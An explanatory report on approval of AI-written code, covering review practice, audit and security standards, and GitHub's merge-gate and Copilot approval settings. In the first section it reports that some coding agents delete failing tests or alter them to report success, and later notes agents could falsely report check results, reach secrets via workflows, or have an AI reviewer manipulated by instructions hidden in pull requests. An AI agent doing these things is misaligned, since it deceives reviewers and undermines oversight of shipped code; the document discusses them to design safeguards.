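# Who approves code written by AI agents: review rules, AI approval and accountability

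## Approval of a code change and what agents alter

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces formal inspection to 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a multi-stage process at IBM. *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026) traces the lighter practice that most teams use today to the open-source projects of the late 1990s and 2000s, particularly the Linux kernel. A review normally ends in an approval, which is the reviewer's recorded statement that the change may go in. The platform that hosts the code can refuse the change until it has that approval.

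Coding agents have changed this arrangement. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and can open, revise or merge changes with little step-by-step direction. Agents now write a large share of new code, and since 2026 some organizations have also let an AI system approve changes.

### One change, from instruction to deployment

In an invented example, an online shop's emailed receipts always round discounts down, so customers sometimes lose a cent. An engineer tells a coding agent to round to the nearest cent and add a test. The agent creates a *branch*, a separate line of work where its edits don't affect anyone else. It finds the rounding function, changes it and writes the test. The result is a *diff*, a list of the lines added and removed, perhaps a dozen in this case.

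The agent then opens a *pull request*, which submits the diff for checks and review and includes a description and a place for discussion. The agent may use the engineer's own account or a *bot identity*, a platform account that belongs to a program. The choice of account determines whose name is recorded as the author.

Opening the pull request sets off automated tests and scans. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lists the usual ones: unit tests, searches for passwords left in the code, security analysis, and checks on outside components and style rules. A team can make any of these a *required check*, which must pass before the change can go further. However, an agent can often edit the checks as well as the code. GitHub warns in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* that some agents, faced with a failing test, delete it or alter the command so that it reports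 success regardless. It therefore advises reviewers to look at changes to the checks before reading any application code, and to ask for a new test that fails on the old behavior, since a test that passes with or without the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

Review comes next. An *AI reviewer*, a system that reads the diff and comments on it, may go first, and the agent may revise the code in response. On a conventional team, a colleague then reads the diff and approves it. For sensitive files, the team may have named a *code owner*, a person or group whose approval is required. A change's *merge gate* is the full set of approvals and checks it needs. If the team's rule counts an AI reviewer's approval toward that gate, it is an *AI approval*; otherwise, the reviewer's comments are advice.

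Once a change passes the gate, someone *merges* it, which adds it to the shared code. With *auto-merge*, the platform does this automatically. Deployment is a separate step that releases the new version to customers. A cautious team releases it to a small percentage of them first and watches for problems. Holkeri points out that a team that can do this and roll back in minutes risks less with any one pull request.

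### Four jobs in one approval

When the colleague approved the receipts fix, one click did four jobs.

Code review was primarily an attempt to find defects. Reviewers seem to be worse at this than their reputation suggests. Monperrus cites a study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, in which most comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent, and another by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there did not catch deep errors of logic. Holkeri adds that review was never very good at catching the problems that break live systems, such as behavior under load. Still, people sometimes catch what no test covers. For example, a colleague may remember that refunds call the same rounding function, and that the finance department wants those rounded down. GitHub argues for human review largely because people have knowledge like this that nobody has written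 into the repository.

The approval also showed that a second person agreed. Auditors call this principle *separation of duties*, meaning that no one person should both make and approve a sensitive change. It guards against dishonest authors as well as careless ones, and it has some value even when the reviewer finds nothing, provided the reviewer looked. The approval record is poor evidence that they did. Voss, a developer writing on a personal blog, observes that a considered approval and a reflexive one leave the same record. Voss cites a 2024 conference study of five large projects, in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a single comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code and had nothing to add, as with a clean twelve-line fix. But the study also found that authors pushed more follow-up edits after approvals without comments, so some of the final code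 was added after the approval meant to cover it.

Review also spreads knowledge. A colleague who reads the fix learns where rounding happens and why it changed. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as an almost accidental benefit for teams, whose engineers learned how a system fitted together by reading one another's diffs. GitHub makes a similar point about junior developers, who learn the history behind odd-looking code from the discussion attached to it.

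Finally, the approval recorded who was answerable for the change. An answerable person is someone colleagues will call when the receipts go wrong and expect to explain the decision. In Holkeri's account, the author and the reviewer share responsibility for an approach once the reviewer has endorsed it. Legal liability is separate and may fall on someone else.

### What happens when an agent takes a role

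One approval could cover all these jobs because the author had thought the change through and the reviewer was another person. If either condition is missing, approval no longer covers them all.

Osmani notes that agents reason about their work, but that the reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Osmani also quotes a developer, from a study of online discussions, who described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A colleague who reviews an agent's diff is in the same position if the engineer who instructed the agent never read it. The record then names two people, but only one has read the change. The problem is worse if the agent opens the pull request under a bot identity and the engineer who instructed it approves the change, because the record then shows two accounts but only one person. Osmani proposes that agents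 attach a log of what they were trying to do and what they ruled out, which would make defects easier to find but would not add a second person.

Using an agent as the reviewer changes a different set of jobs. It can read every diff at any hour, and Holkeri thinks AI tools are arguably already better than people at finding some classes of bug, though an AI author and an AI reviewer may share blind spots. It is less clear whether an AI reviewer spreads knowledge, because it can write an excellent summary of the receipts fix that nobody on the team opens. Holkeri also objects that a bot may flag bugs but "nobody is putting their name next to an opinion".

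GitHub takes the view that whoever commits code is responsible for it, however it was produced. This rule is clear, but it can make someone responsible who only gave the agent an instruction and can't explain the code. Holkeri expects people who haven't worked through a problem themselves to have less intuition for the solution, and to find it harder to take responsibility for it when it breaks six months later.

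None of this would matter much if agents wrote only the occasional patch. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the figures from GitHub's annual activity report: more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, and they numbered 110 million in that one month. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a separate count restricted to public projects, found agent marks on 32.5% of sampled pull requests through September 27. The gap is not surprising, because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories and an agent's draft need not carry a visible mark. Some companies are much further along. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of that company's code in September, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). (That is a share of code and GitHub's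 is a share of pull requests, so the two don't belong on one scale.)

Agents speed up writing code, but people read it no faster than before. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, writes that an engineer at the software company Rewind can open three, five or ten pull requests in a day with an agent, and that the speed at which colleagues read diffs now limits how much the company can merge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence that this problem is general. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, which adopted AI tools at different times, to compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Agents made coding more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

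There is less evidence on how overloaded teams respond. Osmani reports data from Faros AI, which measured 22,000 developers and found that the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani warns that Faros sells to this market, and the increase is hard to interpret without the starting level. If the figure is right, though, some teams have stopped reviewing part of their code without deciding to.

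### Four positions

*A person approves every change.* GitHub's guidance treats AI review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement". The AI deals with mechanical faults first, and a person then judges the rest. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google qualified its April figure by saying that engineers approve the code. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) still reviews every line and accepts responsibility for how the code runs. This position keeps all four jobs with people. Its critics reply that reviewers facing so much code will approve it without reading it, which will make approval a formality.

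*The level of review depends on risk.* Osmani would sort changes by blast radius, meaning how much a mistake would affect. A configuration change gets an automated style check and a glance. A change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and a human who owns that system. Holkeri would also ask whether the team can safely go without understanding that part of the code. The receipts fix is hard to classify because its small size suggests light review, but it touches money. Whoever or whatever assigns the tier is already making a review decision, and choosing too low a tier removes the scrutiny that might have exposed the error.

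*AI approves most changes and people check afterwards.* North's company lets AI approve pull requests. People can then do *post-merge review*, reading all the merged changes or a sample of them. Osmani uses "human on the loop" for the general idea of people auditing the system and spot-checking its output, but on Osmani's own projects a human still decides whether to merge. Routine work no longer waits for a person to read it, but a defect can reach customers before anyone has looked. That may be tolerable for a misaligned button, but much less so for a leak of personal data, which no later correction can undo.

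One view is that people should stop inspecting code line by line, put their effort into stating what the software must do and testing whether it does it, and leave the code itself to machines. Monperrus defends a version that keeps named humans for high-risk and regulated changes. Some developers already work this way. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a solo builder who ships around 40 pull requests a day, has largely stopped reviewing code, and relies on detailed written plans and an automated gate. Osmani questions who else could copy this method, since Chen has neither a large team nor an old system to maintain.

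These positions differ less than their slogans suggest. Nearly everyone quoted here would keep a person involved in approving the most dangerous changes, and nearly everyone would let a machine look first. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an approval is for. If it is mainly for catching defects, an AI reviewer should do the job if measurements show that it finds more of them. But no number of models can provide a second person's agreement where that is what's needed.

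### Which evidence bears on which question

People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. A company can satisfy an auditor and still ship bad code, and an AI reviewer that finds many bugs may still not count as an approver under a given standard. The main kinds of evidence are roughly as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Text of audit and security standards | Must the approver be a second person, or would a documented automated control do? |
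| Platform documentation | Which approval rules can the software enforce, and for which accounts? |
| Audit records | Who approved the changes at a particular company, and did its controls work as described? |
| History of dependency update bots | What happened when teams let programs propose and merge routine updates? |
| Deployment telemetry | Do changes that a risk score exempts from human review cause more failures? |
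| Company reports | Which changes do companies let AI approve, and within what limits? |
| Repository mining | How often do agents' pull requests in public projects merge with no human review? |
| Experiments | Does an AI reviewer overlook the kinds of mistake that an AI author makes? |
| Press reports | How did a company change its sign-off rules after an outage, and who disputes the account? |
| Law | Who must answer for the harm when nobody read the whole change? |

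## What audit and security standards require of an approver

Companies often cite an auditor or a standard to justify requiring a second approver, and five sets of rules come up repeatedly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) is a US law on financial reporting, and SOC 2 is an audit that software suppliers commission to reassure their customers. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and SLSA is a voluntary specification for protecting software against tampering during development. Most of them are less strict about approval than their reputation suggests. Only SLSA generally requires two people to agree on a change, and only at its highest level, where an organization may still exempt particular bots.

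An invented payments company can serve as a test case for all five. It is listed in New York and licensed in the EU, it handles card numbers, and its customers ask for a SOC 2 report. It keeps a small percentage of each sale as a fee. An engineer tells a coding agent to change how the system rounds that fee, and the agent opens a pull request under a bot identity. In the first version, the same engineer reads the diff, approves it and merges it. In the second, an AI reviewer gives the only approval and the change merges automatically. A change to rounding could hide a theft, because fractions of a cent add up over millions of sales, so the company has reason to want a second person to prevent fraud as well as catch bugs.

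### Rules that require a controlled process

Congress passed SOX in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act contains no rule about source code, but it affects the fee calculation indirectly because fees are the company's revenue. If an engineer could alter the calculation unnoticed, nobody could trust the revenue figure. Auditors therefore test what they call IT general controls, which cover who can access the systems, how programs change and how the systems run. For program changes, an auditor typically picks a sample from a list of changes that went live and looks for evidence that someone authorized, tested and approved each one before release.

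The requirement for a second person usually comes from the company's own controls. Many companies base these on a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. Under that framework, managers separate duties that one person shouldn't hold together and choose another control where separation isn't practical. If a company writes "a second engineer approves every change" into its controls, it has to follow that rule, and its auditor will test whether it does. A company could choose a different control, but it would have to persuade its auditor that it addressed the same risk.

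In the first version of the fee change, the engineer told the agent what to change and then approved the result, so one person held both roles that the control is meant to separate. If the engineer had wanted the rounding to favor a particular account, the agent's involvement would not have added another person who could stop it. A company that relies on separation of duties for its revenue systems would therefore have trouble defending this version. It could argue that the agent counts as a second party because it made the change, and BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* gives that argument some support. BDO, an accounting firm, describes a workflow in which an invoice arrives, an AI system drafts and submits the journal entry, and a reviewer posts it, and it treats the AI as the preparer. In that workflow, however, the invoice comes from outside and the reviewer does not tell the AI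 what to book.

COSO's guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), depends on whether management *relies* on an AI system, which it defines as using the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. Its example is a manager who approves a journal posting using only the match that the AI produced. If a person repeats the matching, on all the items or a sample, and records that review, management isn't relying on the AI.

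By this test, the payments company relies on its AI reviewer if it counts the bot's approval as its control over program changes. It also relies on the AI if a person clicks "approve" after reading only the AI's summary, which is awkward for teams that keep a human in the process mainly to satisfy auditors. Emett and colleagues allow reliance, but they want the same standard of evidence as for any other financial-reporting control. The company would need to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. A bot's approval in the pull request would provide very little of this evidence.

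SOC 2 works similarly, but people misquote its text more often. An accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the supplier shows customers the report. The current edition is AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). Its criterion on changes, CC8.1, is a single sentence. According to the copy in Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, it covers changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures, and expects the organization to authorize, document, test and approve them as well as design them and put them in place. CC8.1 doesn't specify who approves a change, mention two people or peer review, or prohibit the author of a change from approving it.

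The stricter wording comes from the guidance around the criterion. AICPA publishes *points of focus*, which describe characteristics that managers and auditors should consider. The one on approval, as copied in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, is that "a process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation". Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents AICPA's 2022 revision of the points of focus as new control requirements, including that "no one can approve or test their own work".

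That may be good advice, but "requirement" is too strong a word for it. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) states that AICPA did not change the criteria and that a company using them doesn't have to meet every point of focus. The two new points on change management that EY lists cover software patches and resilience, not who approves changes, so the separation that Wolf & Company describes was presumably a clarification of an older point. Drata's *Everything You Need to Know About the Revised Points of Focus*, from a company that sells compliance software, relays AICPA's position that managers may adapt a point that doesn't suit them. Openlane's page gives the criterion correctly but adds its own suggestions underneath, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for AICPA's text. One of them is that people with access to the development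 environment shouldn't be able to release changes.

CC6.3, the criterion on access rights, offers stronger support to an auditor who wants separation. It calls for companies to consider segregation of duties when they decide who may access or modify software. That includes deciding whether one engineer may direct an agent, approve its work and merge it. But the criterion only calls for "consideration" of segregation, which leaves room for judgment.

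Whether the engineer's approval of the fee change passes SOC 2 therefore depends largely on what the company has promised. In Openlane's example, an auditor asks for ten signed access forms and finds nine signed, which counts as a deficiency. Approvals work the same way. If the company's description of its controls requires a colleague to approve every change, the first version is an exception. If it requires an authorized engineer to approve after the tests pass, the change could satisfy CC8.1, though the auditor might still object to the engineer's access rights.

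The AI reviewer could also pass CC8.1 if the company honestly describes it as the control and can show that it ran. Sensiba, another audit firm, lists peer code review as one way to test a change, alongside automated tests and user acceptance tests, which suggests that a company has some freedom to change the combination it uses. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes the policy at Mirage, where a bot submits a formal GitHub review for low-risk changes so that the approval is on record for SOC 2.

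People who run these programs are not sure that auditors will agree. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed an audit with no human approver for certain tiers of change, and what evidence the auditor wanted. RK also asked how to stop Vanta's automated test of pull request approvals from flagging such merges as failures. A company's compliance software may be stricter than the criterion because the software's designers assumed that people approve changes.

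### DORA and the independent function

DORA is stricter about separating duties but less specific about the people involved. Its detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is binding law for the financial firms it covers. Article 17 applies to all changes to software, hardware and security settings. Firms must have mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. According to the preamble, this independence is meant to ensure objectivity and avoid conflicts of interest. The preamble also states that changes carry risk "regardless of their scale", which weakens the case for exempting small fixes.

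The engineer in the first version fails this rule fairly clearly, because the same person requested the change and approved it. The bot identity in between makes no difference, since Article 17 covers the function that *requests* a change as well as the one that carries it out. This is the most useful feature of DORA's wording for agents, because the rule applies whether the engineer or the agent counts as the author. If the rule separated only the author from the approver, people could dispute which of them was the author.

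A colleague's approval might not satisfy Article 17 either. A *function* is usually a role or a part of an organization. If two engineers on the fee team approve each other's work all year, a strict supervisor might conclude that one function is requesting, building and approving changes. A more relaxed supervisor might accept the approver's role on each pull request as a separate function. Article 17 allows both readings, and the regulation's preamble calls for requirements in proportion to a firm's size and risk. Some smaller firms come under a simplified regime, where Article 38, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, requires them to document a procedure and record all changes.

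An AI reviewer might count as an independent function, depending on who controls it. The rules on identity require firms to uniquely identify systems as well as people, so a bot account is not a problem in itself. If the fee team writes the reviewer's instructions, chooses its model and can rerun it until it approves, the approval belongs to the fee team. If a separate risk or security group runs the reviewer and developers can't alter it, the company has a much better argument that the reviewer is independent. The company would still need to show who is responsible for the reviewer's decisions, because Article 17 also requires a clear description of roles and responsibilities.

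Article 17 also limits how far a firm could rely on post-merge review. It requires firms to set procedures for reassessing and approving emergency changes after implementing them. This separate rule suggests that the drafters expected firms to approve ordinary changes, including most changes to fee rounding, before implementing them.

### Rules that name people

PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if a company manually reviews its own software before release, according to the wording copied in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed*. The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and how to review code. Management must then review and approve the change as well. People cite the requirement as a rule that a second person must review all code, which gives PCI DSS the most misleading reputation of the five.

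That second condition makes the manual route stricter than a two-person rule. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can be someone with formal accountability for releases, provided that this person is neither the author nor the reviewer, so the manual route takes three people when a human writes the code.

According to WithPCI, a note to the parent requirement, 6.2.3, lets companies perform code reviews "using either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". Requirement 6.2.3.1 therefore doesn't apply to a company that reviews code automatically. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews*, a secondary source updated in November 2026, combines the two routes and describes the rule as requiring someone other than the author to carry out the review "manually or automatically". This would lead a reader to think that a person has to be involved either way.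 The page also numbers the rule 6.3.2, as in an older version of the standard.

In the first version of the fee change, the agent wrote the code, so under the manual route the engineer could claim to be an individual other than the originating code author. The wording might support that claim, but it defeats the purpose of the rule, because the engineer is reviewing work done to their own instructions. An assessor would have good reason to reject it. Whoever the author is, the first version fails because the engineer can't also supply the management approval, since the reviewer doesn't count as management for this purpose.

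The AI reviewer does better under Requirement 6.2.3. It appears to count as an automated process, so the company has a reasonable case if the reviewer checks the code against secure coding rules and looks for vulnerabilities, and the company fixes what it finds before release. However, "automated processes" probably referred to conventional code scanners, and an assessor might want more proof for a language model. Requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for documented approval by authorized parties for changes to live systems. Finding security flaws reliably doesn't give the AI reviewer authority over the company's fees, so the company must still explain who authorized the fee change.

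SLSA is much more explicit that approvers must be people. Its source track has four levels, each adding to the one below. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 requires a reliable history, and Level 3 requires enforcement of the organization's own technical rules. At Level 4, two or more "trusted persons" must also agree to a change before it joins a protected branch, which is a line of development that the repository's settings guard. SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". The two can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two separate reviewers.

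This rule also covers bot accounts. If the agent submits the fee change under its own account, no trusted person has uploaded it, so two humans must review it, and the engineer can be only one of them. If the agent uses the engineer's account, the engineer counts as the uploader and one other human must review the change. Either way, a human other than the engineer has to agree, and an AI reviewer can't take that person's place, however well it performs.

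Level 4 also requires reviewers to check any changes made to a pull request during review, so that their approval covers the code that is merged. This would catch the edits made after approval that Voss's conference study found in open-source projects. The requirement matters more with agents, which can revise a pull request within seconds of a comment.

SLSA lets an organization give a *trusted robot* a permanent exemption to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. A trusted robot acts in "explicitly defined contexts", and no single person can influence its identity or its own code. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside components, and bots that move code between repositories.

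Extending this exemption to a coding agent would conflict with the purpose of Level 4, which is to prevent one person from subverting the software alone. An engineer could tell the agent to change how fees are rounded, and no second person would have to review the change. The definition, read literally, might still allow the exemption, since writing a prompt doesn't alter the agent's identity or codebase. Dependabot is safer in this respect because it does one narrow task and doesn't take free-form instructions. Even if a coding agent were exempt, the exemption would only let its changes through and wouldn't make an AI reviewer one of the two trusted persons.

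Meeting Level 4 doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully. The specification recommends that reviews cover at least security, but the platform can verify only that two authorized people agreed. PCI DSS goes further by making an effective search for vulnerabilities the objective of manual review, though no standard's text can show that a given company's reviewers achieve this.

| Rule | What it requires for approval | The engineer approves the agent's change | Only an AI reviewer approves it |
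|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | Effective controls over financial reporting, which the company designs | Hard to defend for a revenue calculation | Possible, with evidence that the AI control works |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | A process that authorizes, tests and approves changes | Depends on the company's stated control and access rights | Possible if the company has defined it as the control |
| DORA, Article 17 | Independence of the approving function | Fails | Arguable if the developers don't control the reviewer |
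| PCI DSS, 6.2.3 and 6.2.3.1 | For manual review, a separate reviewer and management approval; automated review is also an option | Fails | May meet the review rule; change approval is separate |
| SLSA, Level 4 | Agreement by two trusted humans, with possible exemptions for robots | Fails | Fails |

### How accountants have treated AI controls

No provision in this table contains a specific rule for AI reviewers. The accounting profession has begun to address this with guidance on AI controls in general, and Emett and colleagues' publication for COSO has drawn the most comment from the firms. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects outside auditors to refer to it increasingly. The guidance carries some weight because AICPA is one of COSO's sponsors, but it doesn't amend SOC 2.

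Emett and colleagues want the pipelines that test and release software to include "independent validation steps (human or automated) for AI-related changes". This supports the general idea that an independent check can be automated, but it would be a stretch to read it as permission to drop human approval of application code. The surrounding passage is about changes to AI systems, such as a new model or an edited prompt. A fee calculation written by an agent may not be an "AI-related change", and the publication leaves ordinary change management to existing guidance.

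Their list of AI uses includes, as an example of people and AI working together, a programmer who uses generative AI to write code and then reviews it. The engineer in the first version did the same. They present this as one person working with a tool, and nothing in the example makes the programmer's own review count as independent approval.

Other accountants have drawn different but overlapping lessons from the same publication. UWCISA (2026), a center for information-systems assurance at the University of Waterloo, concludes that the human reviewer is "not a formality", adding, "They are the control." It accepts that people may check only a sample of AI output where less is at stake. The only option it rules out is no review at all. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends setting the amount of human review, approval and separation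 of duties by the risk of each use. Under that advice, a person might approve every change to fees and hardly any changes to a help page.

AICPA is also concerned about the quality of SOC 2 audits themselves. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports on AICPA's 2026 guidance for accountants who inspect other firms' work, and mentions the spread of SOC tools and platforms as a source of new risk. This bears on AI approval indirectly, because a clean SOC 2 report is only as informative as the audit behind it. A company's clean report therefore wouldn't prove that its AI reviewer was a sound control.

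### Strict reading or automated control

People who favor a strict reading can argue that separation of duties deters fraud because the second person has a job and reputation to lose, while an AI reviewer has neither. The engineer can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer in ways that wouldn't work on a colleague, such as hiding instructions to it in the text of the pull request. Emett and colleagues list this kind of attack, *prompt injection*, among the risks that controls must address. Under SOC 2's criterion CC1.5, organizations also hold *individuals* accountable for their control duties, and a company can't discipline a model for approving code that enables theft.

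The strict reading also draws on how language models behave. Emett and colleagues describe model output as probabilistic and sometimes confidently wrong, and say companies should treat it as a claim that needs validation. An AI approval is also model output. If a second model validates it, that second verdict needs validation too, so the chain has to end in a person or a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. An AI reviewer is also harder to audit in practice than a conventional automated control. The conventional control gives the same answer to the same input, so an auditor can test it and then check that nobody has altered the program. An AI reviewer may answer differently on a second run, and a supplier may update the model without the company noticing.

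One argument for treating AI review as an automated control is that auditors already accept automation in sensitive work. Emett and colleagues describe a generative AI agent that posts accounting reconciliations without a person looking at each one, as long as its confidence exceeds a threshold that the company has validated and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a human. If AI can post entries to the ledger on these terms, it would be strange to forbid it on principle from approving a corrected label on a web page. Emett and colleagues also list comparing independent models and testing on prepared cases among the ways to make AI controls reliable. A company could give its AI reviewer a set of changes with known defects every month and measure how many it stops. Few companies know that number for their human reviewers, and the approvals without comment that Voss described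 suggest that at some companies it would be low.

This second case is persuasive for finding defects but weaker for fraud. The reconciliation example shows how a company might answer the fraud objection, because several parties must approve any change to the threshold. Emett and colleagues separately recommend that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve or review its output. Applied to code, separation of duties would cover the reviewer's settings instead of each change. Engineers could propose changes freely, but none of them could alter the reviewer's instructions, swap its model or remove the checks it depends on without other people's agreement.

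Such an arrangement could satisfy CC8.1, and a company could argue for it under SOX and DORA, but it wouldn't meet SLSA Level 4. It also wouldn't suit every change at the payments company. Tests and an AI reviewer might catch a wrong label on a help page, and changing the label gives nobody much chance to steal. The fee calculation, however, affects revenue and customers' money, and the engineer who requests a change to it may know more than the reviewer about where the odd fractions of a cent will go. Even under the looser rules, the company would struggle to justify not having a second person review that change.

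## What repository settings can enforce

A company that has decided who must approve a change can trust its engineers to follow the policy or set its code-hosting platform to enforce it. An auditor can test the platform's enforcement. GitHub is a good example because it sells both a coding agent and an AI reviewer under the name Copilot, so its rules have to cover a program that may write a change, approve one, or do both.

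### How a merge gate works on GitHub

GitHub has two systems for guarding a branch. The older one is *branch protection*, and according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, only one of its rules can apply to a branch at a time. Several *rulesets*, which became generally available in July 2023 (GitHub, 2023), can apply to the same branch at once. For example, a team can let a bot skip the automated tests by listing it as an exception to the ruleset that requires them. A second ruleset with no exceptions can still require the bot to open a pull request and prevent it from deleting the branch.

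A team normally starts by requiring a pull request for every change. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists the number of required approvals as a separate setting, so a team can require pull requests and still merge them without anyone else's approval. Only approvals from accounts with write permission to the repository count. A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. But if the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the block, which seems to include the pull request's author, unless an administrator has restricted who may do so.

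A *code-owner file* matches paths in the repository to people or teams. When the code-owner rule is on, a pull request that changes a file under one of those paths needs approval from only one of its owners. If a team of forty owns the login code, any member can approve a change to it. A separate rule on required reviewers can require more than one approval. It covers up to 15 teams, each with its own list of file patterns, and can require up to ten approvals from each team. An administrator could use it to require approval from two members of the security team for every change to the login code. GitHub applies the patterns in order, and a later one can exempt files that an earlier one covered, so a misplaced exemption can remove the requirement without anyone noticing.

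An approval also has to cover the code that finally merges. GitHub records the diff at the time of approval. If an administrator turns on dismissal of *stale* approvals, any push that changes the diff cancels them. Since an update in 2023, GitHub also cancels them if the pull request's starting point in the main code moves and brings in new changes (GitHub, 2023). The same update stopped people from merging a change by combining approvals from separate pull requests when no single one had enough.

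Instead of dismissing earlier approvals after a new push, administrators can choose a milder setting, which requires only that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest version. If two colleagues approve an agent's pull request and the agent then pushes another commit, dismissal requires both to approve again. The milder setting requires only one of them to do so and still counts the other's approval of the older code. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams that worry about someone slipping new content into an approved pull request. Dismissal is also the more natural way to meet SLSA Level 4's rule on changes made during review.

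GitHub accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "success" for a required check, so a test that never ran can still meet the requirement. Any person or program with write permission can also report the result of any check, so an agent with that permission could report that the tests passed. An administrator can prevent this by naming the app whose results count, and a team that gives agents write access has good reason to do so.

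Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the software when combined. A *merge queue* guards against this by testing each pull request together with the latest main code and the pull requests ahead of it in the queue. It doesn't require new approvals, so no reviewer checks the combined code.

Finally, some people can bypass the review rules. Branch protection doesn't apply to a repository's administrators unless someone turns on another setting. A ruleset has a *bypass list*, which can include roles, teams and apps. An app on the list can merge without review, which is how a team might implement SLSA's exemption for trusted robots. Anyone who can edit the rules can loosen them, merge a change and tighten them again.

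### GitHub's rules for programs that write or approve code

GitHub faced a version of the AI approval problem before coding agents were common. Its GitHub Actions service runs scripts, called *workflows*, when something happens in a repository. Workflows mostly run tests, but they could also approve pull requests, so engineers could write one to approve their own changes. In January 2022 GitHub gave administrators a setting to prevent this. To avoid breaking existing workflows, it left such approvals counting by default, so older organizations that never changed the setting may still count them.

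GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a stricter rule for changes written by GitHub's own agent. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number. Under this rule, the engineer behind the fee change would have needed a colleague to approve it.

The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. Its fuller wording, in GitHub's guide to reviewing Copilot's work, covers someone who asks Copilot "to create a pull request". But anyone with write access can later leave a comment telling Copilot to rewrite much of that pull request, and the guide doesn't exclude that person's approval. The rule also depends on GitHub recognizing Copilot as the author, which it can't do when an agent works through an engineer's own account.

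GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so the workflows that run checks don't start on its changes until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". This step protects the passwords and permissions that workflows can use, which an agent could otherwise reach by editing a workflow or the code it runs. It doesn't count as a code review. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets administrators remove the approval requirement, which remains on by default. GitHub warns administrators who remove it that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

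Removing the click also means that the required checks can all pass before anyone has looked at the change. If those checks run as workflows and the click is still required, Copilot's pull request can't merge until someone has opened it and pressed the button.

### Copilot's approval since September 2026

GitHub's earlier instructions stated that Copilot's reviews "always" left a comment, which neither counted as an approval nor blocked a merge. On September 1, 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that every review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward the merge gate, but if administrators allow it, Copilot can also submit an approval that does.

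Copilot can't approve anything by default, and administrators control the feature at three levels. An enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organization decide; the announcement mentions no way to force them on. An organization can turn approvals on or off for all its repositories, select particular repositories, or leave the choice to repository administrators. Within a repository, administrators can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The feature is in public preview on all paid plans, so these details could change.

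New commits cancel Copilot's approval. GitHub describes this as the same treatment a human reviewer gets, but a human's approval lapses only if an administrator has turned on dismissal, and GitHub's announcement doesn't mention that condition for Copilot. Copilot automatically reviews the new version only if the repository is set to have it review every push.

Neither the announcement nor GitHub's current guide to Copilot code review states directly whether Copilot's approval counts on code that Copilot wrote, but what they do state suggests that it does. The guide describes a Copilot approval as satisfying the required-approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", and makes no exception for code written by Copilot's agent. A few days before the announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests that Copilot's agent opens. The reviewer also has its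 own account, copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]. A team should assume that the approval counts until it has tested this on a harmless pull request.

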